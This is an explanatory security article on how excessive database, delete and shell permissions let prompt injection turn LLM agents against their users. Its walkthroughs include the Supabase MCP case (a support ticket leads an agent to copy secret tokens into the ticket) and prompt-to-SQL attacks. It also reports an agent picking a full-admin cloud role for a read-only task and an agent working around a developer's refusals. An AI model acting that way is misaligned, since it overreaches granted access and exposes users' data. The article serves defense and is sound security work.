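# Excessive Write, Delete and Shell Permissions in LLM Agents, and Their Exploitation by Prompt Injection

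## What permissions does an LLM agent hold, and when are they excessive?

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) inside a program that lets it act through tools, which are functions that search a mailbox, query a database, edit a file or run a command. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and maintain servers, and give them permissions for that work. A permission is the right to perform a kind of operation on a resource, and an agent's permissions are excessive when they go beyond what its task requires. Excessive permissions are a risk because agents make mistakes, and because outsiders can plant instructions in text that an agent reads and so use its permissions for their own purposes.

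### How an agent acts

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI models that call tools repeatedly in a loop. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. The agent program sends the model this request and a description of each available tool. The model returns a tool call, which is structured text that names the email search and supplies the search words. The program runs the search, adds the results to the model's input and runs the model again. The next tool call may fetch two of the messages in full, and the one after that may write the file. The loop ends when the model produces an answer instead of another call.

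The program surrounding the model, not the model itself, accesses the mailbox or the disk, with whatever rights the program has. Everything a tool returns, including emails from strangers, reaches the model as text in the same stream as the user's request.

### Where permission is decided

Four things limit which tool calls an LLM agent can make. First, the developer chooses which tools to offer, often by connecting an MCP server, which provides tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. Second, the agent program may block some commands outright and show an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow the call, before running others. Third, the credential the program presents (a key, token or password) may cover only some operations, such as reading mail but not sending it. Finally, the system that receives the request checks whether the identity behind the credential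 has the right to make it.

A call takes effect only if all four let it through, so what an agent can do with one tool is the overlap of what the four allow:

reach of a tool = tool's functions ∩ program's rules ∩ credential's scope ∩ receiving system's rights

A loose setting in one place does no harm as long as another place blocks the call. If a tool can run only one fixed lookup, the model can't use it for anything else, even if the tool connects with an all-powerful database password. A tool that accepts any database command still can't delete data if it connects under an identity that can only read, because the database will reject the deletion. A loose setting can do harm when the other three places would also allow the call, which happens easily if each was set up on the assumption that another would block it.

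Most agents have several tools, and an agent's permissions include everything those tools allow in combination. These permissions are especially hard to limit when one of the tools is a shell, a command interpreter that can run almost any program on the machine. For example, leaving out a tool for deleting records does little to prevent deletion if the agent has a shell that can read a file containing the database password.

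An instruction to the agent such as "never delete anything" belongs to none of the four places. It affects which calls the model proposes but cannot block a call once the model has proposed it. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with a processor's memory protection, which behaves the same way every time, while a model obeys only with some probability that varies with the input. They point out that if a guard refuses correctly 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%.

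### Least privilege and the confused deputy

An agent's permissions are excessive when they go beyond what its job requires. This standard is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder described in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a right. The same paper recommends that access be off by default, because a mistake that makes a system refuse access comes to light quickly, while a mistake that allows access may go unnoticed in normal use. An agent's excessive permissions can go unnoticed for the same reason, since the agent works normally until something goes wrong.

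Approval prompts come from another of their principles, separation of privilege. If an action requires two keys held by different parties, a single deception is not enough to carry it out.

Applying Saltzer and Schroeder's rule requires knowing what a program's job is. This is roughly possible for a phone app, which does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent's job changes with each request, as Christodorescu and colleagues show with two requests about an issue on GitLab, a site for hosting code. When a user asks the agent to comment that the work on the issue is finished, the agent needs to open one page and write in one comment box. When the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs permission to write. Permissions can therefore exceed what the current request needs, or exceed what the agent was ever meant to do.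 A developer can remove permissions that fall outside the agent's purpose before it runs, but limiting permissions to the current request means working out new limits each time, possibly after the agent has already read text from strangers.

When a program acts for several parties, one party's request can do harm through excess permissions that another party granted. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a "nearly true story" from the computer company Tymshare. Its customers ran a shared compiler and could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare also gave the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics in a file there. The same directory held the company's billing file. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission,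 and Tymshare lost its billing data.

The customer had no right to access that file, but the compiler had that right for another purpose and used it on the customer's behalf. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it ran with "authority stemming from two sources" and had no way to keep them apart. The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the company added the permission.

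Least privilege would have helped only partly here. Tymshare could have protected the billing data by limiting the compiler to the statistics file, but, as Hardy warned, a customer could then have overwritten the statistics by naming that file as the output file. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its use. The customer would supply a token for the output file and the company another for the statistics file, and the compiler would have to use the right one for each job.

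### Prompt injection

An LLM agent is this kind of deputy because its credentials come from a developer or user, while some of what it reads comes from people who don't have those permissions. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the system, as a customer might in a shop's chat window. In indirect injection, the attacker puts it in material the agent reads while working for someone else. The news site The Record gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling an automated screening system to approve it.

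The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into an input such as a web form and the database runs them. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, where a user talks a model into producing something its maker forbids. He argues that developers who confuse the two dismiss injection as an embarrassment for the model vendor, when their own users' data is at risk.

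Mixing data with commands is an old security problem. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, traces it back to telephone switches that took control signals on the same line as the caller's voice, which let people whistle commands into the phone. Phone systems fixed this by moving control signals to a separate channel, which became standard in the 1980s. Parameterised queries similarly prevent SQL injection because the database engine cannot interpret the input as an instruction, whatever it contains (Computer Weekly, *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*).

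A model receives the user's request, the developer's instructions and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark some passages as data, train models to give them less weight, or scan for suspicious text. In December 2025, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), described all these measures as attempts to impose the ideas of "instruction" and "data" on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the ...". The agency prefers to think of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". It thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is, according to a passage quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. Hardy's remedy does not carry over directly either. His compiler had separate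 pieces of code for statistics and for debugging output, and each could use its own permission token, but a model that has read a user's request and a stranger's email produces one tool call from both.

A model that ignored every instruction it came across would not be useful. Christodorescu and colleagues note that tool documentation consists of outside instructions, and that an agent summarising one GitLab issue may rightly decide to read another issue that the first depends on. Whether an agent should change course in this way depends on how far the change goes and on who wrote the text that caused it, about which the agent often has poor information.

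Models have become much harder to fool with prompt injection. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None of the 720 injection attempts, which covered 72 scenarios, succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with an automatic check on actions switched on. Willison, replying in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, wanted more independent confirmation and doubted that any such check could catch malicious instructions that look like a software package's ordinary set-up notes. The test measures how often particular attacks work, whereas withholding a permission from an agent also stops untested attacks from using it.

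### The lethal trifecta

Whether a permission is dangerous depends on what it is combined with. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. If an agent has all three, an attacker can write instructions that the agent will read, telling it to fetch private data and send it to the attacker. Even loading an image from a web address can send data to whoever runs that address, and so can a link the user clicks. Users often assemble the trifecta by accident from several tools, but a single MCP server can supply all of it. Willison observed this of a demonstration involving the database service Supabase, in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*.

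Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, and Willison thinks the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to give up. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, takes this approach by limiting outgoing network requests. OpenAI says injected text can still reach the model and affect its answers.

The trifecta describes data theft, so it understates the risk that write, delete and shell permissions add. An agent that reads untrusted content and can delete records can do harm even if it has no access to private data and no way to send data out. Write permission can also complete the trifecta, because an agent can leak secrets by copying them into a record the attacker can view, without making a network request itself.

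### Excessive agency

The security field's usual name for the problem comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whatever made the model go wrong. A model's honest mistake therefore counts as much as an attack. OWASP names three root causes:

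- **Excessive functionality.** A developer wants an agent to read documents from a repository and picks a ready-made tool that can also modify and delete them.
- **Excessive permissions.** A tool meant to read data connects to the database under an identity that can also insert, update and delete.
- **Excessive autonomy.** A tool deletes a user's documents without asking the user to confirm.

These correspond closely to the four places above. Functionality depends on the tools offered, permissions on the credential and the receiving system, and autonomy mostly on the agent program's rules. OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises email and is tricked by a message into forwarding sensitive mail to the attacker. A tool that can only read mail, a read-only credential, or a rule that the user must press "send" would each have prevented the forwarding.

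Excessive agency ranked sixth in the 2025 edition of OWASP's list of risks for LLM applications. It ranks third in the next edition, which OWASP (2026) released in August, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* links the rise to applications giving models more tools. The ranking combines practitioners' judgement with a record of thousands of incidents, and the two do not always agree. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer clear cases reach public databases, which is plausible but difficult to check. The ranking of excessive agency has better support. In the announcement from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the agent-security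 company Zenity calls it the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly.

### A worked example: the order-query agent

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that answers questions such as "where is my parcel?". The answers are all in one table, *orders*, but the same database also holds tables of customers, payments and access tokens for other services. The agent connects through a database role, which is an identity with a set of rights, and the developer has given it the role that owns every table. The orders table includes a delivery note written by the customer, so the model routinely processes text written by strangers.

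| Right the owner's role holds | Needed? | What a deceived agent could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Read *orders* | Yes | Reveal other customers' orders |
| Read all other tables | No | Put addresses, payment records or access tokens into a reply |
| Insert rows | No | Create false orders, or copy secrets into a record the attacker can see |
| Update rows | No | Redirect a delivery or mark an unpaid order as paid |
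| Delete rows | No | Erase orders and payment history |
| Alter or remove tables | No | Destroy a whole table, or break the shop's other software |
| Grant rights to other roles | No | Give another account access that lasts after the agent stops |

The role holds seven kinds of permission, but the task needs only one. OWASP gives a similar example of a shopping assistant that needs to read a *products* table and should not be able to access other tables or to insert, update or delete records. It recommends enforcing that limit through the database permissions of the identity the tool uses.

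Whether the model can use the six surplus rights depends on the tool. If the tool takes an order number and runs one fixed query, the model cannot use them through it. The owner's role is still a risk, because a flaw in the tool or a more flexible replacement would expose all six at once. If the tool accepts any SQL and the program asks for no approval, anyone whose delivery note persuades the model can use all six. If the role could only read *orders*, the database would reject the other six operations with either tool.

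The permission in the first row of the table is still broader than necessary. A customer asking about a parcel needs to see only their own orders, but the agent can read everyone's. Row-level security, a set of database rules that specify which rows a role may see or change, can limit the agent to that customer's orders if the database has the customer's identity. Even then, a deceived agent could give the customer a wrong delivery date, because database permissions don't control what the model writes in its reply.

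## Why do developers grant agents more than the task needs?

Developers often give an agent excess permissions because a tool fails with a permission error or an approval prompt stops the work, and granting broader access is the quickest fix. Server administrators had this habit long before LLM agents existed, and researchers have studied it most closely among them.

### The permission-denied error

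When a server refuses a legitimate user, a system administrator has to let that user in while keeping everyone else out. Xu and colleagues (2017) studied how administrators do this in *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* They examined 486 real cases from sources such as online forums and mailing lists, according to *From Paranoia to Compliance* (Busch, Klostermeyer and colleagues, 2026). *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023) reports that in 38.1% of the cases the fix granted too much access and introduced a security misconfiguration. People tend to post a problem online when they can't solve it alone, so the rate probably applies more to difficult cases than to an administrator's everyday work.

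Xu and colleagues found that many of the misconfigurations came from trial and error, with the administrator changing settings and the user trying again until the error disappeared. Shen and colleagues describe a file server where a client could not download a video and the log recorded only "Permission denied". The administrator tried several changes, some of which opened the server to more users. The cause was a separate setting that blocked files by name, and correcting it would have solved the problem without giving more users access.

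Trial and error favours wide grants. An administrator fixing a permission error keeps making changes until the error disappears, and a change that is too wide removes it just as the right fix would.

To choose the right permission change, an administrator needs to know which identity the server refused, what operation it attempted and on which object. Shen and colleagues checked five widely used server programs for this information, including the Apache web server and the PostgreSQL database. Depending on the program, between 14.1% and 64.7% of the places in the code that refuse access logged nothing under default settings. Many of the existing messages were incomplete. In PostgreSQL, 73.5% omitted the identity and 64.7% omitted the operation. One common PostgreSQL message names only the table, although the database distinguishes 12 kinds of privilege. An administrator who reads it can't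 tell whether the missing right is to read, insert or delete, but granting all of them will clear the error. More complete messages seem to reduce over-granting. In a test with 32 administrators and six real problems, administrators over-granted 27 times with the original messages and once with messages that supplied the missing details.

Online advice can encourage excessive access. Shen, Shan and Zhou, in *Multiview*, cite a question about Apache whose top-voted answer was to switch off access control completely. A narrow fix may also take more effort than a broad one. In one of their examples, a student volunteer needs to see this year's applications to a university, which only staff can open. Writing a rule for that one folder is more work than opening every year's applications to her, or adding her to the staff group with all its rights. When 20 people, 11 of them professionals, worked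 on five access problems, 44% of the fixes they made without a diagnostic tool were insecure.

Once broader access has fixed an error, nothing prompts developers to review that access. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that excess access tends to go unnoticed, and Shen and colleagues write that it can last for months until an attacker finds it.

Agents can also grant more access than a task needs when they set up permissions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal incident in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account, and an automatic check stopped it.

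### How far cloud permissions exceed need

Serverless applications let researchers measure the gap between the permissions developers grant and those their software uses. In serverless computing, a developer uploads small functions and a cloud provider runs each one when a request arrives. The developer also writes a policy listing the operations the functions may perform on storage, databases and other services. The policy is often in the same repository as the code, so researchers can compare the two. Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) did this in *Permissions on the Loose* for 789 applications on Amazon's cloud, AWS, from public GitHub repositories.

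They wrote a program that works out which permissions a function needs by analyzing its code. The program traces which calls to AWS services the function can make, including those in other code the function uses, and looks up the permission each call requires in a table compiled from Amazon's documentation and programming libraries.

The program then corrects this list against the developer's policy. It drops any permission the policy doesn't grant, on the assumption that the application already works. It also counts some granted permissions as needed even though no call for them appears in the code, because operations such as writing logs can happen implicitly. It does this only if the function already uses the same service in a similar way. What remains is the excess:

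excess permissions = permissions granted − permissions the function needs

Developers granted 538,390 permissions, and the program classified 1,896 of them as necessary. By this measure, 376 applications, or 47.7%, had more permissions than they needed.

The total is so large mainly because of wildcards. A wildcard is a symbol that stands for many operations, such as everything a storage service can do, so one line of a policy can grant hundreds of permissions. Ten applications used a wildcard that covers every operation on every AWS service. Yeboah-Duako and Datta count each operation separately, so these applications add heavily to the total.

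| | With wildcards | Without wildcards |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 184 | 605 |
| Average permissions granted | 2,877.62 | 14.72 |
| Share of all permissions granted | about 98% | about 2% |
| Applications with excess permissions | 59.2% | 44.1% |

The ratio of 538,390 to 1,896 therefore depends heavily on how many operations Amazon offers. The medians, 9 permissions granted and 1 needed, better describe a typical application. Developers who avoid wildcards also commonly over-grant, though on a much smaller scale.

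The program may count a permission that a function needs as excess, because it misses direct web requests and calls made through some third-party libraries. In a test of a handful of the applications with only the inferred permissions, one broken function was traced to a missed call of this kind, though deployment problems prevented testing of others.

Some of the excess permissions came from plans that developers never carried out or tools they used only for setup. One application had 126 permissions for an image-recognition service that its code never called. In another, 517 of 570 permissions were for a deployment tool that the functions didn't need at runtime.

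Sharing a policy between functions also gives them permissions they don't need. In 88.6% of the applications, the developer had written a single policy for all the functions. In one task-list application, five functions needed one permission each, but all five received the same six, so the function that only listed tasks could also delete them. An agent has the same problem when all its tools connect with one credential, because the lookup tool then has the same rights as the tool that edits records.

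### How "don't ask again" comes to mean a shell

Coding agents can interrupt developers for approval even when nothing has gone wrong. Anthropic writes that developers have to make dozens or hundreds of these security decisions a day, often in the middle of a project. Approval prompts give developers a chance to catch mistakes, but the frequent interruptions also give them a reason to stop the prompts.

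Claude Code requests approval before running a command unless a rule already covers it. If the developer keeps approving similar commands, it offers to save a rule that allows them automatically. According to the security company UpGuard (2026), these rules tend to be broad because the agent's next command will probably differ slightly from the last one, so a rule for one exact command would save few interruptions. The suggested rule may allow a program to run with any arguments, so a developer who was happy with one Python script can end up allowing every Python script.

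Allowing an agent to run Python or Node without approval is nearly the same as allowing a shell, because these interpreters carry out whatever instructions a script contains. A script can delete files, read passwords from the disk, send data over the network or start other programs, and the agent can write the script itself. The allow rule applies to the interpreter regardless of what the script will do, so an action that would trigger an approval prompt as a separate command can run without one inside a script.

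UpGuard collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public GitHub repositories and counted the rules that let the agent act without asking.

| What the agent may do without asking | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Search for files with a utility that can also start other programs | 29.0% |
| Run any delete command | 22.2% |
| Download from or upload to any web address | 21.3% |
| Push code to a remote repository | 19.7% |
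| Run any Python script | 14.5% |
| Run any Node script | 14.4% |
| Start another shell directly | 2.6% |

One file can contain several of these rules, so the shares overlap. More than five times as many files let the agent run any Python script as let it run a shell outright. Some developers probably didn't realise that the two give the agent about the same power. UpGuard suspects that some also overlooked the file-search utility's ability to start other programs.

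These files are a biased sample. Developers normally keep such settings out of shared repositories, and those who publish them may be less careful or less experienced than most. A settings file also doesn't show whether the agent ran in a sandbox, where a broad rule would do less harm. The figures are good evidence that thousands of developers saved dangerous rules, but weaker evidence of how common such rules are among all users.

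Anthropic has data on its own users, which avoids that problem. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created an allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have interpreter rules that are "essentially equivalent in practice". It's unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. Nearly everyone who made a rule effectively allowed any shell command if the percentages refer to all active users, but only about half did if they refer to users with a rule.

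Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. These choices are very different, since a single click may cover one kind of command while bypass mode covers everything. The share of interactive sessions that start in bypass mode, 25%, is more informative.

The company published these figures to justify replacing prompts with an automatic check, so it had a reason to make prompts look bad. Since August 2026, the check has been the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user had already chosen another setting. The check also ignores any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code. The June figures describe how people behaved before the check became the default.

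For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 about why they stop checking agents' permission requests. Of the 107 who answered the survey's permissions questions, 20.6% said they approve requests by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that checking every request defeats the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another described reading nothing when they had three hours to deliver. A developer who had worried about permissions at first "stopped caring" once the requests became familiar, which fits Anthropic's report that users approve 97% of permission prompts.

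Even so, 76.6% of the people in this survey said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 23.4% said they would never allow deletion. These answers suggest more caution than the settings files in UpGuard's sample, more than a fifth of which allow any delete command. The samples differ, and people may overstate how careful they are. A developer may also look closely at the first request to delete a file and then save a rule that allows every later one.

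Deny rules would let developers keep some of these limits while approving everything else, but only 1.1% of UpGuard's files had one. Developers may be putting their prohibitions in CLAUDE.md instead, a file of ordinary-language instructions that Claude Code reads. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, used a language model to find 870 security rules in 481 public files of this kind and to judge whether a built-in Claude Code control could enforce each one. Two security practitioners checked a sample. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how closely the control had to fit.

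A developer can write "never" in an agent's instruction file and believe they have taken a permission away, when the agent still has it. A deny rule can enforce a ban on publishing a software package, because the agent program can recognise the command. Enforcing a ban on putting customer secrets in logs requires something to judge what counts as a secret, so a deny rule can't do it. Both bans are plain sentences in the same file, and Yan points out that the developer gets no feedback about which of them a control could enforce.

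### Set-up guides, shared credentials and live data

Developers grant some excess permissions before they see any error or prompt, because the instructions for connecting a tool call for them. *MAP* (2026) examines this in MCP servers that connect agents to SQL databases, using 272 repositories from two public collections. It sorts database rights into read-only, write and administration, and compares the rights that the set-up guide calls for with the operations in the code. If the guide calls for administrator rights for a server whose code only reads, a developer who follows it will grant more than the server needs.

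Ready-made credentials can also give an agent more access than its task needs. *MAP* reports 46 repositories (18.1%) with credentials written directly into their files, including 83 complete connection strings, which contain what a program needs to reach a database and log in. Anyone who reuses such a string gets all the rights of the account behind it.

Many MCP servers also lack a step at which a user could choose narrower rights. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) covers 7,973 live remote servers. Of these, 29% relied on a fixed token or API key, which has no standard procedure for the user to log in and consent. Another 40.55% let any program that could reach them use their tools without authentication.

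Cloud providers supply ready-made permission policies for common jobs, so developers do not have to write their own. Yeboah-Duako and Datta note that these policies frequently grant more than an application requires. The provider can also change them later. In December 2021, Amazon accidentally added the right to read stored files to a policy for its support service, when it had meant to allow access only to information about the files.

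When programs share a credential, each gets every permission that any of them needs. *MAP* gives the example of a reporting server that should only read data but connects through an account it shares with other services. Because some of those services need to change data, the reporting server can change it too. The same problem arises when one credential is used for both development and production. Developers often need to create and delete tables while building an application, and a credential that lets them do this on a test copy also allows it on customers' data.

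Some developers connect agents to production databases because they have no test copy. *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), a post by the database company Supabase, describes "vibe coders", who build software largely by telling an AI what they want, as developing directly on production databases. The writer first wanted to dispute the set-up in a published attack on Supabase's MCP server, but then concluded that people now work this way. The post argues that a security team would never have approved the configuration, but someone building and launching a product alone doesn't have one. Supabase advises connecting agents only to development data and warns developers about the "Always Approve" option.

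Permissions also accumulate as a project grows. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that servers request more permissions when they gain features and keep them when those features are removed. Allow rules persist in the same way. If a developer allows every Python script to run so they can finish an afternoon's work, the rule will still apply months later unless they remember to remove it from the settings file.

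### The case for broad grants

Developers have good reason to want fewer restrictions, because a coding agent's needs differ between requests and can change partway through a task. An agent fixing a failing test may discover that it needs to install a package or read a log outside the project folder. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants could set standing rules for an agent before it started. The participants chose "ask" for most rules, which put off the decision until the agent was running.

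Refusing a request doesn't always give the developer control either. One developer Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex stopped asking and continued another way, and the developer couldn't tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals. Salerno and colleagues note that agents are designed to look for alternatives, which is often what a user wants.

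Interruptions also delay work. An agent that stops for approval while its user is at lunch or asleep does nothing until they return. Anthropic reports that, among team and enterprise customers that adopted its automatic check, users of the check submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). This was not a controlled comparison, and people who choose to let an agent run unattended may differ from those who don't. But a sizeable gain is plausible, since the agent spends less time waiting.

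Frequent permission requests can even lead developers to grant broader access. Anthropic says the payroll company Gusto adopted the automatic check because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing permission checks entirely. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 research papers and open-source systems and compared five commercial agents. It found that the commercial agents tended to offer AI-based guardrails as the only alternative to constant requests, and that users could not always control those guardrails. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 56.1% wanted finer control over permissions or resources.

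These arguments are strongest where mistakes are easy to undo. An agent can have wide freedom on an isolated copy of a project without being able to touch the live system. Practitioners seem to recognize the difference. In a survey, 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 98.1% were more comfortable with read-only access.

The arguments are much weaker for an agent with a fixed job. The shop's order-query agent looks up orders in one table, so its developer can predict that it will never need to delete a payment or alter a table. Giving it the owner's role saves the developer a few minutes of set-up, but the customers whose records it can reach bear much of the risk.

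## How can injected text reach a production database?

An attacker can reach a production database through an agent that already has access to it. Using indirect injection, the attacker places instructions in text the agent will read, such as a support ticket, which can cause the agent to query the database under its own role. The database checks what that role may do, but it cannot check who wrote the text that led to the query. In a mid-2025 demonstration, an attack that began with a public support form reached a table of secret credentials.

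### The Supabase demonstration

The AI security company General Analysis set up a Supabase database for a customer support system. It connected Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to the database through Supabase's MCP server. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* describes three parties that used the database with very different rights.

| Party | Database role | Rights |
|---|---|---|
| Customer (the attacker) | Public role for website visitors | File a ticket and add messages to it |
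| Support worker | Limited support role | Read and answer tickets, with no access to sensitive tables |
| Developer's agent | Service role | Run any query on any table |

The service role is meant for software the developer controls. According to Supabase's *API keys*, it has full access to a project's data and bypasses row-level security. This can be reasonable for a web server, whose code checks who is asking before it fetches anything. An agent that writes its own queries has no such check between the request and the data.

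The attack began when the customer filed a ticket containing instructions for the agent. A support worker could have opened the ticket without harm, because the support role couldn't access the private table of integration tokens, which are credentials for other services. The instructions had no effect until the developer asked the agent to show the latest tickets. The agent queried them, and the attacker's message entered the model's input with the results. The model followed the instructions and made two more tool calls, one to read the token table and one to insert its contents into the ticket as a new message. The customer could then open the ticket and read the tokens.

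The agent had permission to make all of these calls. The tool accepted any SQL, the agent program ran the calls, the credential carried the service role, and the database allowed that role to do everything. But the developer had only asked to see some tickets, a task that required neither access to the tokens nor permission to insert a row. Withholding either one would have stopped this theft.

The agent's insert permission mattered because the attacker couldn't see the developer's screen. A read-only agent might still have fetched the tokens, but it would have displayed them to the developer. Writing them into the ticket let the attacker read them. The attack changed no existing rows and added only one message, which shows that write permission can expose data as well as damage it. Willison points out that a read-only connection prevents the agent from leaking data through the database,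 though he still considers such a connection very risky. An agent may have other tools that can send data out.

### Was row-level security broken?

Supabase replied in September 2025 that there had been no reported leaks of customer data through MCP. It also denied that MCP bypasses row-level security, saying this remained "fully enforced", but acknowledged that the server in the demonstration had been running with higher privileges.

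The statement about leaks is consistent with the demonstration, because General Analysis attacked a system it had set up itself. The statement is weaker evidence that no customer lost data, because the queries in such an attack come from the developer's own agent and use a valid credential, so a victim could easily mistake them for routine work.

Supabase's denial about row-level security accurately describes the software. Its databases run on PostgreSQL, which lets an administrator exempt a role from row-level security, and the service role is exempt. PostgreSQL therefore applied the rules as configured, and the agent didn't exploit a flaw to get around them. The rules still limited what the customer could do directly, but even careful rules on every table would not have protected the tokens from the agent. The company's documentation is clearer on this than its reply, since it states that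 policies "never apply" to the keys that carry the service role.

The exemption covers only row-level security rules. PostgreSQL first checks whether a role has rights to the table, and Supabase notes that even the service role cannot access a table without them. A developer could have kept the agent away from the tokens this way, but would have had to revoke the rights deliberately.

Supabase is retiring the old service-role keys by the end of 2026. Their replacements, called secret keys, carry the same role and exemption. The new keys don't work from a browser, which helps if someone accidentally publishes one on a web page, but that wouldn't restrict an agent running on a developer's computer.

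Before its public reply, Supabase had also changed its MCP server to wrap query results in text that discourages the model from following instructions found in the data. A Supabase engineer who posts on Hacker News as gregnr wrote that the published attacks stopped working after this change, even against weaker models such as Claude Haiku 3.5. Even so, the engineer described the wrapping as a mitigation for an unsolved problem, and Supabase later conceded that its guardrails "reduced risk but did not eliminate it". The wrapping also leaves the database role's permissions unchanged.

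### Prompt-to-SQL injection

Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) had shown the same weakness two years earlier, when most LLM applications were chatbots. For *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, they built a job-listing website with a chatbot that answered questions from the site's database. The model turned a visitor's question into an SQL query, the Langchain software library ran the query, and the model wrote an answer from the results. The chatbot's database connection could run any kind of statement on any table, so the model was the only safeguard.

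"From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks" reports seven attacks on GPT-3.5, each run 30 times. With Langchain's standard instructions, an attacker only had to ask the chatbot to delete a table, change a user's phone number or list the users' details, and it did so every time.

Pedro and colleagues then told the model to refuse any request to change data and to show visitors only their own records. This stopped crude attempts, but they found wording that got around each restriction in all 30 runs. They knew of no way to write instructions that would provably work against every input.

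In two of the attacks, which were indirect, the attacker put text in a job advertisement that took effect when somebody else asked the chatbot about jobs. The first made the chatbot claim that there were no jobs. The second made it replace a user's email address with the attacker's, which could let the attacker take over the account, and then answer the original question as if nothing had happened. The second attack worked only when the chatbot could run several queries for one question, as agents now routinely do.

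Most of the attacks also worked on the other models that could run the chatbot reliably. GPT-4 was the hardest to fool and required more elaborate text. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the email address in the database, but the attack was easier to notice because they either revealed it in their answer or got stuck repeating the change.

Giving the chatbot a read-only database role stopped all four attacks that changed the database. It did not stop the two that read other people's data, or the false claim about jobs.

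Models are now much harder to fool than GPT-3.5 was, so the simplest of these attacks are weak evidence about current ones. But the way people connect models to databases has become less safe. In 2023 a developer had to build a chatbot around the database, and the attacker was often the person typing into it. With an MCP server, a developer can connect a general-purpose agent in minutes and use it with full rights, and the attacker is a stranger whose text is stored in a table.

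The underlying weakness is older than either arrangement. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026), a review of such attacks, concludes that the model usually carries the attacker's influence to a component that trusts its output, rather than creating the vulnerability itself. On the job website and in the Supabase demonstration, that component was a database connection with full permissions.

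Parameterised queries don't help much here, because a deceived agent sends a valid query over a connection it is allowed to use. Limiting the agent to queries written in advance avoids the problem, but *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) points out that the developer then has to predict everything the agent will need to look up.

### From stolen tokens to encrypted records

Sean Park, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, has since built a test agent called Pandora on a sample database for *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*. He extracted restricted records that the agent's instructions told it to withhold. He also described how text stored in a customer's record could make a support assistant send phishing emails to the company's staff. In that case, the harm comes from the assistant's email tool, and the database only stores the instructions.

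*Pwning Agentic AI Part II*, which Trend Micro published in 2026 under its TrendAI name, describes three more demonstrations. One repeated the Supabase pattern with an MCP server that was supposed to be read-only. An agent that sorted support tickets read a table of tokens and posted them in comments that the customer could see. This worked because the server had a publicly known flaw that let a query escape the read-only restriction, and the server's database account had write permission. The database would have rejected any writes if that account had been limited to reading, which is how Supabase's read-only mode works.

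The faulty server had more than 100,000 downloads on Docker Hub, a site for sharing packaged software. It was still available there in January 2026, about five months after another company had disclosed the flaw. Docker confirmed the problem within two days of TrendAI's report and then removed the package. Park writes in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* that the server had ended up in countless production systems, but a download count doesn't show how many copies were connected to live data.

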